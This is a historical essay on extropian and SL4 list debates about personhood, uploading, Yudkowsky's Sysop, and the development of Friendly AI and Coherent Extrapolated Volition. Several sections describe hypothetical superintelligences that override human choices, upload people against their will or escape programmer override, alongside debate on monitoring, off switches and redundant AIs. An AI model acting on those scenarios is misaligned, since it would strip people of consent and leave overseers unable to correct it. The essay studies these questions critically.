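Osborn preferred to value the dead by what it would cost to replace them. He put a lost infant at $10,000 to $15,000, mostly for the mother's time and medical care, and an adult at many times that, because replacing an adult also meant paying for 18 to 21 years of upbringing. Because he based the figure on wages, he thought the loss of a baby might amount to $100 for a mother in a cardboard shack and $1 billion for Melinda Gates. He also ranked adults by productivity, and said he would choose men over women for a place in a lifeboat. Atkins told him to take his accounting elsewhere. She also pointed out that he had left out the parents' grief, and that the costs of pregnancy are already paid by the time a child is born.

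Osborn's figures estimate the cost of having another baby, but having another baby does not help the first one. Transhumanists were well placed to see this, since den Otter had refused to accept even an excellent successor as compensation for his own death.

### What an infant might become

Unlike a guide dog, an infant can usually grow into an adult human. YP Fun appealed to this potential, but Osborn thought it would matter only if somebody proposed killing all infants, because there was no shortage of them. Osborn's objection treats potential as something a society needs enough of, whereas the usual argument is that each infant has its own future to lose.

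Newstrom made the fullest argument of this kind on 23 May, drawing on the Extropian Principles. He asked how extropians could demand immortality yet cut short an infant's life, citing Perpetual Progress, and how they could assume an infant would never improve itself, citing Self-Transformation. He thought Intelligent Technology made infants more valuable than before, since science might take them beyond existing human limits. He also cited Practical Optimism, and read Self-Direction as protecting the independence an infant would later have.

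In More's definition, extropy includes a system's capacity for improvement. Newstrom asked whether killing an infant increased or decreased *its* capacity for improvement, and the answer is clearly that it decreased it. But someone who wanted to maximize total extropy could reply that the resources spent on this infant would produce more improvement elsewhere. Newstrom's argument works only if each individual's extropy counts separately, and the Principles do not specify whose extropy to count. The argument also could not persuade Corbin, who had told Smigrodzki on 9 May that he did not need authority from the Principles for what he chose to believe.

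Protecting children for their potential would also protect more than most people want. An embryo has potential too, and if cloning worked well enough, a skin cell would also have it in a sense. The philosopher Michael Tooley had raised a similar problem in "Abortion and Infanticide" (1972). He argued that if a chemical could make a kitten grow up with a mind like a human's, it would not be seriously wrong to withhold the chemical, or to stop the process before the kitten had developed such a mind. Peter Singer, in *Practical Ethics* (1979), objected that a potential king does not yet have the rights of a king. Defenders of potential can answer that a baby given ordinary care is already developing a human mind by itself, while a skin cell or an untreated kitten is not. This answer excludes the skin cell but not the embryo, and it gives little protection to a dying child who will never develop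 much further.

Some members thought the list should not discuss any of this. Newstrom welcomed hard questions about the Singularity but said that proposals to devalue human life belonged in another forum. The cryptographer Wei Dai had more sympathy for Corbin, who had met with hostility for explaining an unpopular philosophical conclusion. Osborn said he had received many private messages of support, all from men who wished to remain unnamed. The public thread may therefore understate how many people agreed with him, though his word is the only evidence for these messages.

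### Bradbury's Ninth Law

On 13 May Bradbury told the thread that the progress of the Singularity would make every moral debate "highly relative". He called this his Ninth Law, leaving the lower numbers for more important laws he had yet to discover. In his example, an advanced intelligence argues successfully that its copies, its children or the forebears who made it are using their share of matter, energy or computing time badly. He said they should then willingly give up that share for the sake of "the overall extropic vector".

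Bradbury regarded the whole debate about children's rights as a by-product of how humans reproduce. He thought anyone able to design their offspring would want them to start life with the experience of many adults, which would leave no infants to argue about. But a moral question does not become relative because it no longer comes up. If people abolished prisons, they would have no prisoners to mistreat, yet it would still have been wrong to mistreat the earlier ones.

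Atkins wrote that if this was the future, "you can count me out", and that she would fight it by every possible means. She added that the discussion was about children's rights now. She was right about the thread, but Bradbury's example also includes forebears, and ordinary humans would be forebears to a posthuman.

His example depends on the word "willingly". An infant cannot agree to an argument because it cannot follow one. An adult can, but a far cleverer mind might persuade adults of almost anything, true or not, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the sacrifice was right. A being that wanted real consent would have to leave its forebears able to refuse.

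On 24 May Bradbury, who had earlier suggested that empathy makes us human, asked whether the law should let posthumans turn their empathy down to zero. The hard question for transhumanists, he wrote, was what "we" would be if some of us came to see little difference between recycling old cars and recycling five-year-olds. He thought that insisting this must never happen would doom civilisation, because it would require a police state everywhere and rule out space colonisation. Atkins (2002) saw no connection between forbidding such an act and either result. Bradbury had a point if "never" means making the act physically impossible on every distant settlement. But most laws don't make what they forbid impossible, and countries ban murder without watching everyone all the time.

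In the same message he wrote that the list's members could better apply their intelligence to famine in southern Africa, where mothers might have to choose which of their children to feed, and Atkins agreed.

### Adults below the threshold

Reason's definition depends on who does the testing. Suppose a being with ability *a* counts as a person when:

*a* ≥ *k* × *A*

Here *A* is the average ability of the group that sets the standard, and *k* is the fraction of that average the group requires. In an invented example, an infant has an ability of 1, an adult 100 and a superintelligence 1,000,000, and *k* is one half. The threshold is 50 when adults set the standard, so infants fall below it. It rises to 500,000 when superintelligences set the standard, and adults then fall short by a much wider margin than the infants did. Likewise, no ordinary adult could pass a Turing test in which a superintelligence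 tried to tell its peers from everything else.

No poster in the May threads seems to have drawn this parallel outright, so it is an inference from Reason's definition. Atkins came closest, though she did not mention superintelligences. When Osborn called an infant "a rather dumb animal", she answered that the two of them were rather dumb animals too, so this was hardly an argument against infants. Osborn wrote that the point at which an intelligence becomes a person would be important to anyone who took superintelligences or uploading seriously, but he did not ask what this would mean for his own status as a person.

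Someone who holds a capacity standard can avoid the parallel by keeping the threshold fixed. John Rawls compared moral personality to being inside a circle, since a point near the edge is as much inside as the centre is. If adults are inside, they stay inside when cleverer minds arrive. But the threshold then needs a justification that does not depend on the average ability of whoever is judging.

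Tooley argued that a being has a right to something only if it can want it, and that it can want to go on existing only if it has a concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences. Newborns lack this concept, so in his view they have no right to life, and he suggested about a week after birth as a practical limit for infanticide. Singer and the philosopher Helga Kuhse later suggested 28 days. Singer also reserved the word "person" for rational and self-conscious beings. Ordinary adults meet both Tooley's and Singer's standards, however far a superintelligence exceeds them. An obvious objection is that a newborn can lose a long and happy future even if it can't want one yet.

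These philosophers defended much less than Corbin did. His limit of five years would include children who talk, make plans and fear death, and who easily pass Tooley's test. Tooley and Singer also thought it wrong to make a being suffer even if it has no right to life, so nothing in their accounts of personhood supports repealing the laws against child abuse. Even their narrower proposals met strong resistance. A letter in The New York Review of Books argued against Singer and Kuhse that the government may overrule families to protect disabled newborns. A decade after the list's dispute, two other philosophers defended "after-birth abortion" in a medical ethics journal and received death threats, as the Uehiro Centre's *Liberals Are Disgusting* reports.

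According to Dr. Y's notes on her "Postscript on Infanticide", the philosopher Mary Anne Warren granted that killing an infant is not killing a person. She still thought it wrong, largely because other people value infants and would gladly look after them. Her argument resembles Reason's remark about cats. It would protect ordinary humans for as long as some superintelligence was fond of them.

A fixed threshold would be more secure, but only if superintelligences accepted it. Smigrodzki, Corbin's most persistent opponent, did not believe in any ethics that all minds would have to accept as they accept mathematics, and Corbin (2002) agreed with him in *Relativism of values, ideas, rights, memes*. Smigrodzki was still quite willing to force people to abstain from infanticide. If both were right, Tooley's argument would not necessarily persuade a superintelligence, and the safety of adults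 would depend, as an infant's does now, on what the more powerful party happened to want. Atkins told Reason that his own preferences would partly determine what kind of future he could expect, and called the thought sobering.

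## People who refuse to upload

A superintelligence that counted ordinary humans as persons and wished them well would still have to decide what to do about people who turned down its offers. Suppose a healthy woman of sixty understands what uploading is but refuses it, along with any treatment for ageing, so she will die at about ninety. Nobody has pressured her, and her choice endangers no one else. Between 2000 and 2002, members of the lists took positions that would have led to very different treatment for her.

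If someone refuses to upload, a superintelligence could leave her alone, neither helping nor interfering. It could protect her where she is, keeping stronger minds away but letting her age. It could scan her brain without disturbing her and keep the scan in case she dies. Or it could upload her against her will.

She has to refuse medicine as well as uploading, because uploading is not the only way to avoid dying of old age. In December 2001 Jeff Bone, a member of SL4, recalled an actuary's estimate that people who never aged or fell ill, and whom nobody murdered, would live about 600 years on average before an accident killed them. He inferred that almost everyone would be dead by about 1,200, which is too gloomy. If the yearly risk stays constant, the share of people still alive after *t* years is:

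*e*^(−*t* ÷ 600)

At 1,200 years, this is about 13.5 per cent. Someone who wanted the medicine but not the upload could put off the hard question for centuries, and for much longer if a superintelligence also prevented accidents.

A woman who refused to upload would probably not live to ninety just because the uploads left her alone. In January 2002, list member Wayne Hayes imagined an upload thinking about a client's question for a month while the flesh-and-blood client finished a cup of coffee. Eugene Leitl answered that nobody interacts with a "statue-littered landscape" except by bulldozing it. Louis Newstrom thought the uploads would not bother, since the statues would not affect them. But people who bulldoze something usually just want the land, and rarely have anything against what is on it. The woman could not escape by moving away either. When a member called sayke proposed running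 off to Alpha Centauri, Yudkowsky told him that even Andromeda would not be far enough from a malevolent Power.

### How the Sysop would work

In March 2000 Yudkowsky described the Sysop to den Otter as an AI that carried out a set of instructions "for lack of anything better to do". It would offer people the chance to upload and improve themselves, and would stop anyone who accepted from harming others. To do that, it would have to stay more intelligent than all of them, and either have stronger physical defences than theirs or control their access to the outside world. He thought the second was more likely.

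He called the means of control an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program can make of another. A word processor saves a file by sending a request to the operating system, which checks whether the program has permission and then either writes the file to the disk or returns an error. An upload who wanted to move matter would send a request to the Sysop in the same way, and the Sysop would carry it out unless this would harm somebody who had not agreed.

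A year later, Yudkowsky was asked about "computronium", matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible. He answered that each person would own and control their own, but that an attempt to violate somebody's citizenship rights would "result in an API error" (quoted in Worley, 2001, *Sysop vs. Liberty*). The same night, he explained that all the matter in the Solar System would be "SysopMatter", which would behave normally until someone tried to "zap someone without their consent". A starship and anything its crew built at their destination would also be SysopMatter, so nobody could escape the rules by emigrating.

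He added that "unmodified biology can probably be safely Sysop-free". Nothing would have to enter the body of the woman of sixty, because the protection works on the attacker. If a Power tried to take her house apart, its tools would not respond. She would not need weapons or anything to bargain with, both of which she would have lacked in den Otter's world of competing uploads.

Yudkowsky wanted the Sysop to divide resources equally. In March 2001 he guessed at a unit called the Minimum Living Space, enough matter for a superintelligence to run at full speed without filling its storage before the universe ended or new space became available. He estimated that the Solar System held billions, if not quadrillions, of these units for every person alive. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to give it one unit, ten if it was to have the right to reproduce, and perhaps a thousand if it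 had an urge to reproduce. Yudkowsky presented this as a forecast of what a well-designed AI would choose, since its programmers would not make the rules.

The woman wants a house, a garden and thirty years of meals, so her share would be far more than she needs. It would also protect her in Hanson's economy, where ordinary humans without savings cannot live on an upload's wage. Her refusal would be worth little if she had to upload in order to eat. The rule about new citizens also helps, because a copy that starts life with a Minimum Living Space does not have to work to pay for its electricity.

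People could not do everything they liked with their shares. Justin Corwin asked whether he could simulate some roughly human-level minds, let most of them get hurt, and then erase them all, to settle a small point in game theory. Yudkowsky told him to simulate them in too little detail for any citizen to form. Bradbury asked about making a conscious girlfriend who remembered agreeing to take herself apart after 24 hours, and would do so. Yudkowsky thought this was probably child abuse, but that it might be acceptable if a real woman had come, through the natural growth of her personality and "without coercion or false beliefs", to accept being copied, altered and erased. If agreement reached this way could permit something so extreme, a refusal reached the same way should count for a good deal.

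Yudkowsky did not want humans to do the enforcing. In September 2000 Alex Bokov defended an "EarthWeb", in which people would pool their judgement through markets and reputations, and would control matter by consensus. Yudkowsky replied that he had no confidence in any process whose only intelligent parts were humans, and that even benevolent humans, himself included, were "just not that smart". He also thought that human-written software of this kind would be easy to break, and that whoever broke it would control the Solar System. Refusers might have another reason to agree with him, which he did not mention. They could easily be a small minority on valuable land, and a planetary consensus might go against them.

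### Den Otter's objections

Den Otter asked the list to imagine that a government gave everyone a chip implant that watched their behaviour and corrected it whenever they were about to harm somebody. He guessed that most members would be furious, and asked why greater intelligence should make the same arrangement acceptable. Yudkowsky answered that people distrust governments because humans evolved to be corruptible and have an incredibly bad record. An omniscient AI, he wrote, was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after women. If the programmers succeed, this answers the fear that somebody will abuse the chip, but it doesn't answer a person who would object to the chip even if it only ever prevented murders.

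Den Otter also asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" Yudkowsky had considered giving the programmers an override, but thought the anxiety it would cause was worse than the danger of not having one. People would have good reason to be anxious about a few programmers who could overrule everybody. Without an override, though, the woman has nobody to appeal to if the Sysop changes its mind about her. Her protection was provisional from the start, because Yudkowsky described his instructions as suggestions for a happy outcome in case the Mind failed to discover other motivations.

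Yudkowsky thought the danger of such a change would pass within hours. Den Otter replied that the longer a mind exists, the more chances there are for something to go wrong, and called this "pretty much a mathematical certainty". But the total risk can stay small even as the chances add up. If the risk of disaster is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the risk over all time stays below 2 per cent. Yudkowsky expected the risk to fall in roughly this way because he believed the reasoning that bears on a mind's basic goals is finite and the mind would soon complete it, but he gave no evidence for this. The long-term risk matters less to the woman, who needs the Sysop to stay reliable for only thirty years, than to den Otter, who hoped to live forever.

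Den Otter's best-known objection concerned freedom. Yudkowsky had argued that life inside the Sysop would feel no less free than life as a lone Power, except to someone who wanted to infringe the rights of others. Den Otter answered that there are two kinds of freedom. Under the Sysop, he said, you can go anywhere, but "you carry your own partial prison around in your head", like the young man in *A Clockwork Orange* whom the state conditions against violence. With separate Powers, you may have to stay inside your own borders, but you are master there, and your enemies are at a distance instead of in your body. When Yudkowsky told him to think of the Sysop as an operating system, not an enemy, Den Otter, who used Windows 95, replied that operating systems could be enemies too.

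The prison den Otter described is mainly a prison for uploads, because their thoughts, unlike the woman's, would run on matter that the Sysop controls. If he was right about life inside a Sysop, she would have a decent reason to refuse uploading.

Gordon Worley made a similar complaint in 2001. He did not want anyone telling him what he could do with his own nanobots and computronium, and he preferred living free at the risk of destruction to living safely in a cage. Yudkowsky answered such critics with a "Standing Challenge", which Jim Fehlinger quoted in his reply. Critics had to name a specific act that people should be free to perform but that a Sysop would forbid. Worley's claim to his nanobots does not meet this challenge. But if a Sysop uploaded everyone for their own good, the woman could meet it by naming dying as the forbidden act.

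Emlyn O'Regan objected that nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky replied that the question was how far you expected the Sysop to make these decisions correctly. That seems right for many decisions, but the woman might agree that a superintelligence would judge her interests better than she does and still hold that the decision is hers.

Den Otter thought that several independent Sysops would be safer than one. He pointed out that a command on a passenger jet goes through only if most of the main computers vote for it, so he proposed building between three and ten AIs at once. Yudkowsky thought that people trust committees because one human's blind spots may offset another's, and that a well-designed mind would not have such blind spots. In his view, designers who wanted redundancy could put several versions of each component inside a single mind.

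Suppose three Sysops each fail with probability *p*, independently of one another. The chance that at least two of them fail is:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If three minds vote and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the majority fails only 2.8 per cent of the time. But Yudkowsky had guessed that a single Sysop had a 30 per cent chance of working. If each mind has a 70 per cent chance of failing, the majority fails 78.4 per cent of the time, which is worse than relying on one. Voting helps only if each mind is more likely than not to work, and it helps much less if one team builds them all and makes the same mistake in each. The outvoted minds must also accept the result. Den Otter joked that the members of his "Assembly of Independent Powers" might start by trying to assassinate each other. A second Power could protect a woman who refused to upload if the first turned on her,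 but she would be unlikely to survive a war between them.

Yudkowsky told Fehlinger that the Sysop was only his prediction of what a well-meaning superintelligence would decide to do. If the superintelligence found the arrangement unnecessary, he said, it would not adopt it.

### Uploading without consent

In April 2002 Spike Jones described a scenario that members had discussed at an Extropy Institute conference, in which a new AI uploads everybody into a simulation without their noticing. Yudkowsky answered that any true superintelligence could do this, but he knew of only one person, Michael Anissimov, who had talked about doing it to "recalcitrant sentients" without their consent, in order to save computing resources. Yudkowsky thought this would violate Friendliness, the quality he wanted to build into AI so that it would be and remain beneficial to humans. He also thought Anissimov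 might have changed his mind. The argument about saving resources is weak anyway if people have equal shares, since anyone who stays biological wastes only their own share.

In *Definitions of friendliness?*, Corbin (2002) deeply hoped that an AI would be considerate enough to upload everyone, because they would be better off "whether they realize it or not". At the very least, he thought, their lives would be indistinguishable from their current ones, except for having "no chance of halting" and fewer red lights on the way to work.

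These promises conflict in the woman's case. A life indistinguishable from her present one ends at about ninety. If the AI keeps her alive, she will notice something odd by the time she is 130, and if it doesn't, she has gained little except the traffic lights. Corbin also agreed with Samantha Atkins that the AI should tell the truth to everyone it would not harm. Someone who had refused to upload might be badly shaken to learn that it had happened anyway, so she would be among the last to hear. Her ignorance would not make the upload harmless, just as a vegetarian whose host secretly feeds her beef has a grievance even if she enjoys the dinner.

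Yudkowsky replied that uploading people without their consent, as an alternative to exterminating them, was "friendly, but not Friendly". He said the same of a mind that took 99 per cent of the universe for itself, left humans to live in the rest, and helped them on request. Both outcomes are far better than extermination, but the first mind takes a decision about people's own lives away from them, and the second takes their share of the universe. By then, he was treating people's own choices as a design principle.

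Leitl said the exchange showed once again that people didn't agree on what Friendliness meant. Yudkowsky had never claimed that they did. He said he only had to get the "structure" right, meaning roughly how the AI would work out and correct its goals, while the AI had to get the content right. The woman's right to refuse is part of that content, so she is less secure than his first answer suggested. If the AI thought the matter through and sided with Corbin, Yudkowsky's personal view would not stop it from uploading her.

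In May, Leitl warned that unless something protected them, most people would die within hours or days once machines had built an ecology of their own. Corbin (2002) concluded that it was very important for AIs to have a built-in incentive to be "reasonably nice" to humans. The next day he explained that this included things most people would not consider nice at all, such as forcibly uploading them and exiling them from Earth as a transmission. People would survive this, unlike what Leitl predicted, but these are the two worst options, and a mind able to upload six billion people could presumably have left some room on Earth for people who refused.

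### Keeping a scan

Bradbury objected, telling Corbin that uploading people without consent would violate self-direction, the sixth of the Extropian Principles. He wrote that some people might prefer to develop by themselves into "Aristoi", the godlike elite in a novel by Walter Jon Williams, which they could not do inside a Sysop. He compared the Sysop to a womb, and said that having got out of one he would not climb into another without a lot of thought. On this view, the superintelligence must let a woman who refuses to upload die at ninety, even if it could easily save her.

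Atkins answered with the harder case of a madman who will destroy himself and others, and is too mad to agree to treatment. She said somebody has to treat him, restrain him or kill him. She then imagined a compassionate superintelligence among humans so mad that they would wipe out one another and the saner people too. She would not be surprised if it kept scans of everyone, current to within a fraction of a second, so that it could bring them back in different circumstances after a calamity.

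This is a good argument about the madman, who cannot weigh the offer and endangers other people, but the woman can weigh it and endangers no one. Atkins did not claim that everyone who refuses is mad, though she thought life in a simulation could be just as free. Her proposal is also milder than Corbin's first one, because a person the AI scans goes on living as before, and nothing further happens unless that person dies.

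Corbin agreed with Atkins about the scans and went further, calling it "no less than criminal" not to keep them. He asked those who disagreed whether their conscience would let them leave people they found marooned on a raft at sea to die, and whether they would fail to resurrect prehistoric humans if that became possible. He thought all these cases would look extremely similar to a benevolent AI.

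The cases differ in what the person wants. Castaways nearly always want to be rescued, so the crew can safely assume that an unconscious one would too. Nobody has ever asked a prehistoric hunter whether he would like to live again, so it is reasonable to guess his answer. The woman who refuses to upload has had the offer explained to her and has said no. She is more like a sailor in a sound boat who waves the ship away. A decent captain would make sure the sailor understood the weather forecast, and might leave him some food and a radio, but would not force him aboard.

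Corbin could reply that a scan takes nothing from her. She keeps her house and her thirty years, and if the AI later wakes the scan, it can again ask the woman who wakes what she wants. Death is permanent, but an unwanted revival can end as soon as she objects. If only expected benefit matters, the AI should always try to revive her, because even a small chance that she would be glad outweighs a few minutes of distress.

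That reasoning does not stop at one attempt. Suppose the AI took ten scans a second and kept them all. Over thirty years it would have:

10 × 31,557,600 × 30 ≈ 9.5 billion

If the woman who woke said no, the AI could try an earlier scan, perhaps from a night when she was afraid of dying, and keep trying scans until one said yes. Few people would refuse in every mood of their lives. To respect her refusal, the AI would have to accept the decision she reached after thinking about it and stop trying other scans.

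A person who is scanned is at the mercy of whoever holds the scan. In the February exchange with Wayne Hayes, Yudkowsky promised that if he and Leitl were both uploads with unrestricted power over Earth, he would protect the flesh-and-blood Hayes from Leitl, though he could not vouch for what his future self would want. Bradbury instead offered to keep an uploaded version of Hayes with "no information loss", but he would not guarantee it any running time, because he thought the goals of near-gods would probably override those of ordinary humans. He then asked Hayes, presumably as a joke, to describe the worst moment of his life so that he could have it replayed endlessly. Bradbury did not ask whether Hayes wanted to be uploaded, though two months later he invoked self-direction in his own defence.

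Even a Sysop that was only trying to protect the woman might end up with something like a scan of her. Bone pointed out that warning people of disasters in time would require detailed simulation. In May 2002 Leitl argued that the Sysop would have to run many very detailed models of the people concerned even to make short-term decisions, and Yudkowsky demanded to see his numbers. If Leitl was right, a model good enough to predict the woman might be a person, the kind Yudkowsky had told Corwin he could not create for an experiment.

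### When rescue and choice conflict

In most emergencies nobody has to choose between saving people and respecting what they want. The castaway wants to be saved, the unconscious man would probably want to be, and Atkins's madman has no settled choice to respect. But the only remaining reason to save the woman of sixty is that somebody else thinks her choice is bad for her.

A person's reasons for refusing to upload might matter. If she simply prefers an ordinary, mortal life, a superintelligence has no factual mistake to correct. But she may refuse because she believes that an upload would be a stranger with her memories, and a superintelligence might know whether she is right. Yudkowsky's standard for valid agreement ruled out agreement based on false beliefs. If someone applied it to refusals too, a mistaken refusal would not count, and the AI could upload her anyway. Doctors may tell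 a competent adult that she is wrong to refuse an operation, but they normally may not use her mistake as grounds to operate without her consent.

In December 2001 Brian Atkins, who spoke for the Singularity Institute on SL4, suggested something close to the doctors' rule. If the Sysop could not make people completely safe, he wrote, it would probably just inform them of the danger and "let them decide what they want to do". Bone doubted this, fearing that a Power tasked with making the world safe would trade away liberty for safety, as he thought governments were doing after the attacks of 11 September. He also noted that "safe" is itself a value judgement. Atkins was discussing dangers that the Sysop could not remove, but it could prevent the woman's death, so his answer covers her only if it also applies to people who could be saved but do not want to be.

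A Sysop that followed it could still help her without using force. It could offer the treatment for ageing separately from the upload, ask whether she objected to a scan that nobody would run without her permission, and repeat both offers until she died, since many people who are calm about death at sixty feel differently at eighty-nine. If she still said no, Bradbury's principle would require the Sysop to let her die, and so would Yudkowsky's distinction between friendly and Friendly. Corbin would have the Sysop save her despite her refusal. Yet within a week of calling it criminal not to keep scans of people, he was proposing to repeal every law against child abuse because he thought outsiders should leave households alone, which would have denied legal protection even to a four-year-old who wanted it.

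## How protecting humans became the aim of Friendly AI

In August 1999 Yudkowsky said he would move against anyone who tried to program human survival at all costs into the first AIs. In May 2004 he listed what such an AI should be for, and the first aim was "Defend humans". Members of the extropians list had been urging a similar aim on him since 1998, but the dated texts only partly support the conclusion that they won the argument.

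### Friendliness in 2001

The Singularity Institute began in 2000, with Brian Atkins as its first funder. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky described his plans up to 2000 as an attempt to get "a superintelligence, any superintelligence, as fast as possible". Under those plans, the AI would follow only whatever moral truth it found, and was not required to protect anything in particular.

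*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), which the Institute launched on 15 June, defined Friendly AI as AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. Its quick summary included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". For someone who refuses to upload, the word "involuntary" means that the summary covers a death she is trying to avoid but not one she has chosen.

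Yudkowsky expected sceptics to object with stories like one in which people ask an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole Solar System into a computer to do so, killing everyone. He answered that the story alarms people only because everybody who hears it, sceptics included, already knows that the AI has behaved badly. Because human minds contain that knowledge, he argued, a designer could try to build an AI that acquires it. Two years earlier he had told the list that neither he nor anyone else had any clue what was right.

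He did not want the AI to copy the opinions of its programmers, so he divided a human being into three layers. The "panhuman" layer is the complex mental equipment that at least 99 per cent of people share. The "Gaussian" layer consists of abilities and strengths of emotion, which vary along a bell curve. The last layer is personality, including a person's beliefs. He thought the AI should base its values on the first two layers and ignore the programmers' personalities.

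Yudkowsky then imagined superimposing all human minds. Selfish people each favour somebody different, so their selfish wishes largely cancel out. The wish for everyone to do well is the same in each person, so it adds up. He also gave the example of two children, one who wants a whole candy bar and one who wants to split it evenly. Giving the first child three-quarters would not be a fair compromise. Likewise, if 95 per cent of humanity thought equal shares were fair, the AI should ignore the 5 per cent who each thought it fairer to own the Solar System.

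This method gives human survival strong weight. Two people can't both own the Solar System, but they can both stay alive, so their wishes to live add up instead of cancelling out. The method handles a prejudice that nearly everyone shares less well, because that would add up too.

Yudkowsky now treated objective morality as one possibility among several. He wrote that he would take it "if I can get it", but thought some goals could be worth having without it. He also wanted the AI to understand that its purpose came from the people who made it. If its makers felt "a horrible sinking sensation in the bottom of their stomachs", it should realise that something had gone deeply wrong. In 1999, by contrast, he had promised to protect a superintelligence from interference.

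### "Fluffy funny or hungry beaver?"

Eugene Leitl doubted that such an AI would belong to anyone except its makers. "If you make it, it's most assuredly yours," he told Yudkowsky in June 2002, in a thread on the extropians list called "fluffy funny or hungry beaver?" He trusted nobody "who goes on two legs" to build one. If an AI were about to take off, he would instruct it only to shut down, and would use high explosive if necessary.

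Yudkowsky replied on 9 June that the AI would examine its programmers' moral judgements, work out what kind of thinking had produced them, and keep only what was not peculiar to those few people, rather than store their conclusions. The programmers would serve as "sample instances of humans". The result would be an AI that "belongs to humanity", and it would have no special reason to listen to Yudkowsky if Leitl was saner.

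Yudkowsky asked Leitl to imagine that the AI had watched their argument. It would have seen Leitl make his case, Yudkowsky decide whether to accept it, and the other subscribers decide whether they wanted Yudkowsky to accept it. If the AI learned from this why people find an argument forceful, it could judge Leitl's for itself. In 1998 Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to overrule human opinion by a standard independent of humans, but now the standard came from them.

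That is a fair answer to the charge that Yudkowsky would impose his own morality. Leitl also complained that anyone who builds such a machine has already decided for everyone else, and Yudkowsky replied only that he would exert no undue influence. His real defence was that the alternatives were worse. He expected either a successful Singularity or extinction, and argued that attempts to slow research would hold back universities before companies, companies before the military, and democracies before rogue states. He kept asking Leitl for a better plan, and Leitl admitted that he had no specific scenario.

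Leitl called absolute enforcement evil, whatever the rules were. Yudkowsky saw no moral difference between making a gun fail and threatening the gunman with prison, except that the first works better and frightens people less. But he said he had already stopped talking about the Sysop and regretted raising it, because people kept confusing it with Friendly AI.

Bostrom stated the new aim in an academic paper the following year, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003). He proposed friendliness as a superintelligence's top goal, and argued that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. He left the choice of goals to the designers, but warned that a careless choice might produce a machine that turned the Earth into paperclip factories. He had made a similar argument to Yudkowsky in December 1998, saying that superintelligences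 should be built with strong moral drives.

### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had objected that designers who choose an AI's goals may choose badly. By 2004 he wanted the AI to work out what humanity would choose. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. That is his decision, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

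To find people's volitions on harder questions, the AI would model each person's mind and predict how it would change under four conditions. The first is more knowledge, as with the boxes. The second is more time and greater ability to think. The third is becoming more like the person they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified to discover his motive. Killing Steve would then not help Fred. The fourth is growing up further in the company of other people, since nobody develops in isolation.

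These predictions are uncertain, so the AI has to track three quantities. "Spread" measures how far the possible answers scatter. "Muddle" measures how much a person's wishes conflict, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as they are now.

The AI then looks for wishes that cohere, meaning that many people hold them strongly and clearly and few people strongly object. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might therefore override a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves will probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill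 people's lives with cheesecake today.

The AI acts on people's wishes where they cohere and leaves other matters for people to decide. If human wishes are too chaotic to predict at all, it should fail visibly and do no harm. It might also begin by replacing itself, since Yudkowsky saw the procedure only as a way of asking people what kind of superintelligence, if any, they wanted. Within two days of writing the essay, he was revising it. He feared that his rules about agreement would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to improve, and decided to keep them in the starting design only if they did not hinder improvement.

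Much of this resembles Yudkowsky's 1998 plan. He still thought that people's moral opinions contained serious errors, and he still wanted a greater intelligence to work out what was right. But the new plan required only facts about what people would decide, while the old one had relied on moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone wants. If every open-minded human would accept some moral argument, the AI should discover it while predicting what humans would accept. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that any single theory of this kind existed, but his new plan did not require one.

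The change also made the wish to live some of the clearest evidence available to an AI trying to learn what humans would want. In 1998 Yudkowsky had dismissed that wish as a product of evolution, with no bearing on what was right. But most people would probably keep it however much they learned. In his essay, Yudkowsky listed the "lives and liberties" of the six billion people then alive among the things he valued.

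But he did not make survival a fixed rule. He refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He conceded that if 80 per cent of humanity were selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He was certain that something about the future would horrify his contemporaries, and one of his guesses was that everyone might have to upload "whether they like it or not". He had once ruled out even the smallest interference with a person who had not agreed to it, but he was no longer sure of that position. The summary of 2001 had promised an end to coercion, so the woman of sixty would have been safer under it.

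The programmers would have no larger say than anyone else. They, or a "Last Judge" they appointed, might review the predicted outcome before the final launch and refuse to go ahead, but they could not adjust it. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky wrote. To explain why, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence who sincerely feared ruining the future. He would advise them not to trust their present beliefs and to give the whole world a say. They would give an atheist like him the same advice, so he ought to follow it himself. The argument should persuade anyone who suspects they may be wrong, but it gives a fanatic without doubts no reason to share control.

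Yudkowsky considered giving every individual whatever they alone would want, but decided that this was too risky as a starting point. People could move from a collective decision to the individual arrangement later, but not the other way. He worried particularly about infants. A six-month-old baby doesn't wish to become an adult human; that idea comes only from its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated the baby's wishes alone might turn it into a kind of super-infant, whereas an AI that consulted everyone could take account of adults who wanted the baby to grow up. Infants would then depend on other people's concern for them, as they did in Mary Anne Warren's account.

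Yudkowsky thought arguing about what the AI would decide was great fun and a waste of time. Members of the SL4 mailing list who wanted to argue about it first had to donate $10 to the Singularity Institute for 48 hours, or $1,000 for a pass that lasted until the Singularity.

### Happiness, regulation and growth

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that AIs should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and value it as their own reward. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he found the Institute's approach too vague to hold anyone to. He argued that only a superintelligence that knew most of humanity well could separate the three layers and determine what was Friendly. Until then, the AI would learn from whatever its programmers considered "valid", "good" or "mistaken", words the Institute had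 not rigorously defined.

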